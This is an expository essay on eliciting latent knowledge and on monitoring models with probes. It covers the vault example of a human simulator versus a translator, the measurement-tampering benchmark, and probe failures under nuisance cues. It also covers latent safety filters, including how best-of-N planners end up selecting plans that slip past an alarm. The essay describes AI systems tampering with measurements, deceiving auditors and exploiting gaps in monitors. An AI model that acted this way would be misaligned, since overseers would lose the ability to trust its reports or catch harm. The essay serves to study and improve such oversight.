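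The most natural hope is that a preference for simple reporters will select a translator, because the predictor already represents what is going on and a translator only has to put that into people's terms. If the predictor stores what is at each position in space, for example, the translator can find the diamond by searching the positions. But another predictor might use concepts with no short translation, while simulating a person would be no harder than before. The same preference would then select the simulator.

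Even a linear probe can have this problem. A weighted sum is far too simple to simulate a person, but it doesn't have to if the predictor already represents what a person would conclude. A language model trained on human writing probably represents this, and the vault's predictor has to represent how the video will look.

Consistency across questions is another hope, and researchers already train probes on it. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no labels. It takes a question with "yes" attached (x⁺) and the same question with "no" attached (x⁻), and looks for a probe p that minimises

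(p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when the probe is certain. If the diamond has been stolen, a confident translator gives probability 0 that it is still there and 1 that it is gone, while a confident human simulator gives 1 and 0. Both have a loss of zero. Even a more elaborate check would pass a mistaken but consistent picture of the vault, as the coherence standard for belief does.

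One prize-winning idea was to penalise reporters that give different answers for nearly identical latent states, since the human simulator's answers can change abruptly. Suppose that in a series of thefts, a screen goes up in front of the camera faster each time. Once it goes up between two frames, the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing has changed in the vault. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding "not" barely changes such a state but completely changes its meaning, so the penalty would fall on the translator for correctly changing its answer.

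Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers help a second AI with another task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. A translator's answers should help because they contain information about events the camera missed. A simulator could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words, but engineers could prevent this by allowing only fixed answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. Even then, the simulator could encode information in its answers to questions that the video leaves open. The Center's extreme example is what is happening on the dark side of the moon, but another such question is whether someone tampered with the camera. The Center considered it substantially more pessimistic to assume that a simulator would use such an elaborate code, and gave prizes to proposals that only such a code could defeat.

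It gives less support to plans to recognise a simulator by how easily the simulator could be adapted to predict human behaviour. The counterexample is an obfuscated human simulator, which does the same computation in a scrambled form that nobody can reuse. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, even the scrambled version may be simpler. This seems far-fetched for a small probe, since ordinary training does not reward scrambling. It becomes more plausible if engineers train the reporter against a detector of simulators.

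Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later proposed finding the normal reason the diamond appears safe in cases without tampering, then testing whether the same reason applies to a new case. The Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses prime numbers to explain why that may be hard. A number n passes the Fermat test for a base a if aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Primes pass for every smaller base, and most other numbers usually fail. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every base that shares no factor with it. Better tests show that 561 is not prime, but nobody knows whether an equally good test exists for every way of deceiving a camera.

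### The measurement-tampering benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into an experiment with short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list. A "protector" and a "robber" then change the list, and three measurements check whether it contains something as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains something as hard, and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one tampered case, the robber removes the diamond, but a hard rock remains in the list and the protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they always succeed. A small language model learns to predict the measurements, and the aim is to turn it into a detector of whether the diamond is in the list.

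The measurements always matched the truth in the trusted set but sometimes didn't in the untrusted set, where the detection methods had no access to the true labels. The researchers kept those labels for evaluation and scored each method by how well it separated real positives, where all three measurements succeed and the diamond is there, from fake positives, where all three succeed but the diamond is gone.

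Plain accuracy would have been as misleading here as it is for rare damage. The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, and 10% of the untrusted programs were fake positives. A detector that repeated the measurements would be right about 92% of the time, but its AUROC for distinguishing real from fake positives would be 0.5, no better than chance.

The other three datasets contained stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, texts edited according to a list of rules, and programs that can pass their tests without being correct. The best method on most datasets was a probe for evidence of tampering, trained to separate trusted cases from untrusted cases whose measurements contradict each other. A contradiction suggests that someone tried to tamper and partly failed, and a probe that recognises failed attempts may also recognise successful ones.

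On the diamond programs, this probe and three other methods beat the simple baselines. The paper reports in one passage that they came nowhere near a probe trained on the true labels, but in others that they almost matched it. The researchers' online summary, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, gives the less favourable account.

The stories give the clearest evidence on whether accuracy carries over. A probe trained on the true labels was almost perfect, so the information was there for a probe to read. But probes trained on the trusted set, where every label was correct, did significantly worse than guessing at telling real positives from fake ones. Apart from the probe trained on the true labels, the probe for evidence of tampering did best, but it was still far from perfect. On program correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines, but that result is harder to interpret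 because even training on the true labels worked badly.

Researchers have since tried to make better use of the unlabelled cases. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains several classifiers to fit the labelled data and pushes them to disagree on the new cases where they already disagree most. A few labels from the new data then show which classifier to keep. Lee et al. had proposed a similar procedure in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. On the tampering benchmark, ACE was competitive with earlier methods without using any untrusted measurements.

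ACE needs an assumption about how often the possible meanings of the labels give different answers. A version that assumed they differ at least half the time did poorly when the true rate was lower. In that comparison, Daniels and colleagues also used the true test labels to match each classifier to its meaning. The method can reduce the number of labels needed to settle which meaning is right, perhaps to a handful, but someone still has to supply them.

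*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* treats the benchmark as one example of the broader problem of training a strong model with a weaker supervisor. Researchers had found no reliably helpful technique for that problem, but the paper suggests that detecting tampering may be easier because it has a more specific structure. A test can also be too easy. In *mad research update*, EleutherAI describes training detectors of unusual behaviour on easy examples and testing them on hard ones. On the original task, a detector could have scored perfectly by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice" or "Bob", so EleutherAI replaced the two names with varied sets of names.

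*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the distinction between translator and simulator. It trains a language model under several levels of oversight, includes the level in the model's input, and then asks for the behaviour suited to an ideal evaluator. No training case has an ideal evaluator, so good results at the lower levels may not carry over to that request, just as good results on simple vault videos may not carry over to videos people can't check.

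### Eliciting knowledge without reliable labels

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, an Anthropic study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods meant for questions that people can't answer. They suspected that earlier tests had been too easy, so they built harder datasets. The linear probes they tested included CCS and a PCA probe, neither of which needs labels. The PCA probe uses the direction along which the difference between "yes" and "no" activations varies most. The researchers also trained an easy-to-hard probe on labelled comparisons of numbers and applied it to other questions.

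One difficulty is that something other than truth may stand out more in the activations. The researchers took school mathematics problems with one right and one wrong solution, and added a character who agreed with a solution chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2. The effect was worse when the methods were used to judge whether political statements were true. Every method except ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched a statement's political leaning better than its factual accuracy.

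A second difficulty is that real training data may contain almost no examples of the thing people fear. The researchers tested this with sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them got above an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on comparing numbers instead, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B version. An engineer who had labels only for numbers would have had no direct way to tell which result to expect.

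In mathematics, the effect of balance was less predictable. CCS and PCA probes did much worse when every training solution was right, but as well as usual or better when every one was wrong, which surprised the researchers. A balanced dataset also isn't enough by itself to produce high scores. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the researchers' own summary, attributes the low scores on balanced command data partly to features such as answer length.

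The last dataset mixed mathematics with political value judgements that have no agreed answer. A good probe would give confident scores for the mathematics and uncertain ones for the politics. Several methods ranked right mathematical solutions above wrong ones with an AUROC over 0.8. But for every method that used no true labels for these questions, mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores. At 50%, the scores would be about as extreme for politics as for mathematics. High accuracy on answerable questions therefore didn't make a probe's confidence a useful sign of which questions were answerable.

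Combining several probes or adding easy labels to CCS sometimes helped, but not reliably. The researchers could measure these failures only because they had the answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use, a method could fail unnoticed until it did serious harm. Their experiments are indirect evidence about the vault, since people know the answers to the factual questions in them. But a character's opinion is close to what a human simulator would report, and it misled probes even when the right answer was readable from the model on the unmodified problems.

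### Equal accuracy and unequal sensitivity

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, studied what happens when a probe's target usually occurs together with something else, which the paper calls a nuisance. Let T be 1 if the target is present and 0 if not, let N do the same for the nuisance, and compare two scores:

s₁ = T,  s₂ = T + αN,  where 0 < α < 1

s₂ is at least 1 when the target is present and at most α, which is less than 1, when it is absent. Both scores therefore rank every positive case above every negative one and have an AUROC of 1, but only s₂ changes when the nuisance alone changes.

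Klein then measured this effect in two language models, using training data in which the nuisance matched the target 90% of the time. Klein selected linear probes that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one and edited the test texts to change only the nuisance. The table gives the resulting shift in score as a percentage of the average difference between texts with and without the target.

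| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 54–83 | 25–63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42 | 11–33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 11–22 | 6–25 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "not" | 3–12 | 2–11 |

For some of the restaurant probes, rewriting the sentence about food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite verdict. Replacing neutral words with synonyms moved scores by only 1% to 6% in a typical case, so the probes weren't reacting equally to any edit. Across the settings, more accurate probes were sometimes less sensitive and sometimes more sensitive to the feature they were supposed to ignore.

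The training data caused most of the shift. When the nuisance matched the target only half the time, the average shift fell to 8% or less for gender and for the product reviews, though for food it still reached 28% with Qwen. The probes relied on first-person wording once the training data paired it with negative reviews, even though the two have no natural connection.

Choosing probes differently also helped. Klein's most useful criterion was accuracy on the cases where target and nuisance disagree. For restaurants with Qwen, using it instead of ordinary accuracy cut the shift from 69% to 54%, and to 34% when the candidates included probes from which Klein had removed the nuisance's direction. AUROC fell by about 0.01. The study covers only linear probes on two mid-sized models. The edits weren't always clean, and language models judged most of them.

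In the vault example, the nuisance is whether a person would think the diamond is safe. On cases people can check, this matches the truth 100% of the time instead of 90%, so we can't use those cases to select a probe that tracks the truth over one that tracks what a person would think.

Scores can also drop sharply when a test set contains misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to predict three properties of what a request requires, including its effect on the world. On the main test set, probes on four language models got all three right for 92% to 95% of requests. On 220 requests with deceptive surface cues, they did so for only 58% to 62%. Classifiers that read only the text fell further, from around 85% to below 40%. The activations therefore contained something more robust than the wording, though the main test scores did not show how much more robust it was.

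### What the held-out cases must include

Suppose a robot's arm can block its only camera, and a probe predicts whether a plan will break a vase. The test set needs plans that break the vase while a person watching the video would think it intact, and plans that leave it intact while the person would think it broken. It also needs ordinary cases, where the person would be right, because a probe that always contradicted the person would score 100% on the disagreements alone. Klein gives the same warning about the criterion that worked best. Engineers should report accuracy separately for each combination of what happened and what a person would conclude, since a few disagreements barely affect the overall score.

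The test needs correct labels for cases the person gets wrong, and the way engineers get those labels limits what the test can show. If they add a second camera, a direct translator will pass, but so will a reporter that predicts what a person with both cameras would conclude. That reporter would still fail on a plan that makes both cameras show something false.

Two correct answers were enough to choose between two fixed hypotheses, but a real reporter might have learned to see through some tricks and not others. The test should therefore include kinds of deception that were absent from training and from the choice of probe. If the reporter gets n independent cases right without an error, engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate on cases of that kind is below

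1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 14% for 20 cases and 1% for 300. It doesn't apply to other kinds of deception, or to plans that a planner finds by searching for the probe's mistakes.

If the reporter fails on these cases, it may have learned to imitate people, or the latent state may contain no readable sign that the vase will break out of view. To tell which, the damage test needs a second probe trained on the true labels of separate disagreement cases, just as Roger and colleagues trained a probe on true labels to find out what was readable. If the second probe succeeds where the reporter fails, the information was available, but the reporter didn't learn to use it in its original training.

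## Whether a damage warning has to reflect the model's belief

A damage probe may be good enough for an engineer who wants a robot to stop before it breaks a vase, but useless to an accident investigator who wants to know whether the robot expected to break it.

The engineer pays for missed damage and for unnecessary stops. Suppose a share b of plans would cause damage, and the alarm misses a share m of those and stops a share f of the harmless ones. The average cost per plan is

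b · m · (cost of damage) + (1 − b) · f · (cost of a stop)

This formula doesn't depend on whether the model or the probe computed the answer. On this view, an alarm only has to be right often enough on the plans it will check. A two-layer probe that reads the arm's side and the vase's side is a perfect alarm even if the planner never combines the two. Being faithful to the model can make an alarm worse, since a probe that exactly reports the model's forecast repeats the forecast's mistakes, while one that adds information of its own may avoid some of them. A human simulator would also work, as long as the robot only encounters situations that people judge correctly.

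### Latent safety filters

Robotics already has alarms of this kind. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy describe one, the latent safety filter, in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. It starts with a failure classifier ℓ, which gives a latent state a negative score if a failure is visible in it, such as sweets lying on the table. A value function V extends this to the future:

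V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(f(z, a)) )

Here f is the world model's prediction of the next latent state. V(z) is the lowest score the robot will reach if it does its best to avoid failure from now on, so a negative value means failure is unavoidable. Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent state and calculates its V. If the value is above a small positive threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup policy picks the action with the highest V.

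In one simulated sequence, a robot lifted a block from between two others and knocked them over. The classifier flagged a failure only at step 28, once the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. They deliberately gave the arm a poor policy, which spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, the arm spilled them in 4 of 15, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The classifier was a two-layer network trained after the world model, so it may have done some of the computing itself, but the filter reduced spills either way.

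The filter depends on the world model's forecasts. It worked on Skittles bags of new colours but failed on M&M's bags, which are stiffer and move differently. It also fails when the latent state lacks the relevant information, as with the overheating wax in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, point out that an optimistic world model makes the filter step in too late. Their version of the filter compares predicted latent states with the ones that follow, and uses the lowest V within a margin that grows with recent prediction errors.

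Engineers can also choose the threshold so that the classifier catches a set share of failures. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) does this for a filter that takes a picture of the outcome to avoid, so a user can change what counts as a failure without retraining. The guarantee covers the measure of similarity to the picture, but not the learned value function, even though the same threshold is applied to both.

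### Safe and unsafe situations that share a latent state

A filter can always avoid missing failures by refusing nearly everything. In November 2026, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian published a way to measure how much of this caution the latent state forces on a filter, in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They sort recorded cases into cells of similar latent states and similar actions. If a filter makes one decision per cell and must not miss any recorded hazard, it has to refuse every cell that contains one, along with all the safe cases in that cell. The share of safe cases in such cells is the overlap:

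overlap = (safe cases in cells that contain a hazard) / (all safe cases)

Suppose three cells contain 50, 30 and 20 safe cases, and the last two also contain hazards. The overlap is 50%, even if the second cell contains only one hazard.

Their experiment used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. A block stood in a random place, visible to the camera, and an action counted as a hazard if the ball touched the block or a wall. They compared latent states from three sources: the planner's own world model, the same model also trained on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on those labels. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of all hazards.

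| Latent state the filter reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 0.96–0.97 | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Planner's, also trained on safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The filters refused fewer safe actions than expected from the overlap because their classifiers can make different decisions within a cell. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of episodes ended with the ball hitting something, compared with 7% with the separate encoder.

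The researchers also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, because moving the block hardly changed that state. No readout of this planner's beliefs could have warned about the block. The best alarm came from an encoder that is not used in planning. This strongly supports the engineer's view, though the evidence comes from only one maze and one world model.

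The filter met its 2% limit overall but missed 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, as the table shows, so a low average miss rate can hide a much higher rate for one kind of hazard. The limit also covers only random actions like those in the recorded data. Mootz and colleagues leave the actions that a planner proposes to future work.

### A planner that picks the missed plan

Suppose a planner generates 10,000 candidate plans, 500 of which would cause damage. A probe that catches 99% of the damaging plans lets 5 through. If it also wrongly stops 1% of the harmless plans, it lets 9,405 of those through, and its accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 99%. A plan picked at random from the 9,410 that remain has about a 0.05% chance of causing damage.

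But a planner picks the plan that scores highest on the task, not one at random. If reaching straight across the table saves time, damaging shortcuts score highest, and the planner picks one of the 5, which is certain to cause damage. If damaging plans had scored lowest, the chosen plan would have been harmless. Accuracy over all plans therefore does not bound the risk of the chosen plan.

The risk grows with the size of the search. Let ε be the probability that a random candidate is damaging and gets past the probe, which is 0.0005 here. If such plans outscore all harmless ones, the planner picks one whenever its N candidates include one, which has probability

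1 − (1 − ε)^N

This is 0.05% for one candidate, 4.9% for 100, 39% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 10,000.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove a more general result, in which some harmless plans may score well too. For any score t, let A be the probability that a candidate is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let B be the same for an unsafe one. The chosen plan is unsafe with a probability of at least

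(1 − A)^N − (1 − A − B)^N

This is the chance that at least one unsafe plan, but no safe one, passes the filter and scores above t. With 10,000 candidates, B = 0.0003 and A = 0.00001, this chance is 86%. The proof assumes independent candidates, so it doesn't cover planners that refine plans step by step.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, found the effect in simulated robot tasks. They used a simulator with deliberate errors to predict what each candidate action would do. From the actions predicted to be safe, they took the one with the highest task score. On the same recorded decisions, this rule chose an unsafe action 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. However, more search did not make the robot less safe overall. With a rule that weighed safety against progress, the share of episodes with a violation fell from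 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75, and to 4.5% with an error-free simulator.

Making the alarm reflect the model's beliefs would not solve this problem. Khattar and colleagues' simulator was itself a forecast, and an alarm that faithfully reports a wrong forecast still lets the damaging plan through. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports that common planners sometimes exploit errors in released latent world models in this way, and that the models cannot be used to distinguish such plans from good ones.

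Ordinary tests may give no warning either. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), searching harder with a learned task score worsened results on all but one robot task, and the usual checks on held-out data had not predicted this. A threshold calibrated on ordinary plans has the same weakness, because the planner's search changes which plans the threshold is applied to. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this kind of change feedback covariate shift and adapts calibration to it for models that help design molecules.

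One remedy is for the planner not to always choose the highest-scoring plan. If it picked at random from the 1,000 best plans that pass the probe, at most 5 of which would be damaging, the risk would be at most 0.5%, though the chosen plan would be somewhat worse. Khattar and colleagues tried a rule that favours high scores without always taking the top one. At the best settings, it reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% of episodes for one kind of simulator error and from 9.5% to 7.2% for another.

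Engineers can also test the chosen plans directly. If the planner and alarm together choose 300 plans on independent tasks and none causes damage, engineers can be 95% confident that the risk of damage is below 1%. That result holds only for the same planner, the same kinds of task and the same number of candidates. To keep the risk below 1% for 10,000 candidates whatever their scores, the probe would have to catch 99.998% of damaging plans. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 damaging test plans without a miss.

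### Whether the model foresaw the damage

The right repair depends on whether the model predicted the damage. If the planner predicted that the vase would break and chose the plan anyway, its objective gives too little weight to damage. If it didn't predict this, a heavier penalty on predicted damage won't help, and the world model needs better data or a better sensor. An alarm trained on real outcomes may sound in both cases. In the maze, the separate encoder's warnings about the block would have suggested that the planner represented the block, even though the planner's latent state barely encoded it.

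People also hope that a readout of information the model uses will hold up better in new situations. Probes that depend on surface cues do not hold up well. *False Sense of Security* turned harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure, such as "How to make a bread" instead of "How to make a bomb". Its probes still flagged most of these as harmful, so their accuracy on these requests fell to between 8% and 37%. But the paper did not test what information the language models used, so the result doesn't show that a probe of that information would have done better.

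The best evidence that it would comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly on five tasks, such as judging whether a price lies between two limits. They first used interventions to locate the activations that carry each task's key intermediate results. They then trained one kind of probe to predict correctness from these activations and a second kind to predict it from the activations at the last word of the prompt. They tested both on questions with changes that should not matter, such as a different currency symbol or spelling. On unaltered questions, the average AUROC was 0.90 for the first kind and 0.88 for the second. Across ten altered versions, the averages were 0.78 and 0.71.

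A more elaborate method did best on eight of the ten. It copies the intermediate result from a new question into runs on old questions that the model answered correctly, and checks whether the model then gives the answer that this result implies. However, some early-layer activations strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. A planner's record of the arm's position could be similar, since every plan depends on it.

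The truth direction that works across the most areas as a monitor may not be the best one for improving a model's answers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on facts, logic, fiction and other areas. Probes trained on a single area scored only about 0.55 on lies told to agree with a user, but a probe trained on every area worked on all of them. The researchers then added truth directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most directions specific to one area strengthened its preference for correct answers, while the general direction weakened it. The effects were small, and the test covered only factual questions.

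In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ranked language models' attention heads, the parts that move information between words, in two ways. One ranking measured how much each head affected the answer, and the other measured how consistently it encoded a relation, such as "opposite of", across languages and question formats. In each of four models, the two top-ten lists had at most one head in common. A vector built from the influential heads on English examples made "sweet" 56 percentage points more likely as the opposite of "salty". A vector built from the same heads on multiple-choice questions mainly made an opening bracket more likely. Vectors built from the consistent heads made "sweet" more likely in both cases, by 49 and 35 points.

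The evidence on robustness is therefore mixed, and none of these experiments involved predicting the consequences of a plan. An engineer who wants an alarm that works in new situations should test it in new situations, whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads.

### Evidence for each purpose

A claim that changing the representation would change the plan needs an intervention, and the most accurate probe may point to the wrong thing to change. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why for linear probes that predict a number. Along each principal direction of the activations, such a probe has the weight

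w = (covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of cases and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance, even one that arose by chance.

Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years. The probe without a penalty fitted the data best, with a squared error of 0.07 compared with 0.25 for a penalised one. But copying one person's activations along the unpenalised probe's direction into a run about someone else had almost no effect on the decade the model predicted. With the penalised probe, the same swap cut the squared distance to the first person's decade from 13.7 to 7.1. Some of the unpenalised probe's better fit was probably overfitting, since the researchers measured it on the training data, but they found the same pattern in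 a small model for which they could test every possible input.

| Purpose | Must the probe reflect the model's belief? | Evidence needed | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm on familiar plans | No | Rates of missed damage and false alarms on new plans of the same kind, for each type of damage | Plain accuracy, or one average over all types of damage |
| An alarm on plans selected by search | No | How often the chosen plans cause damage, with the real planner and its full number of candidates | Any accuracy score over all candidates |
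| A finding that the model foresaw the harm | Yes | Cases where the model's forecast is wrong and the probe follows the forecast, plus signs that the forecast affects how the planner rates plans | High accuracy on cases where the forecast is right |
| A claim that changing the representation would change the plan | It must reflect what the planner uses | An intervention before the planner chooses, with controls, that shifts its ratings in the predicted direction | A probe that decodes damage perfectly |
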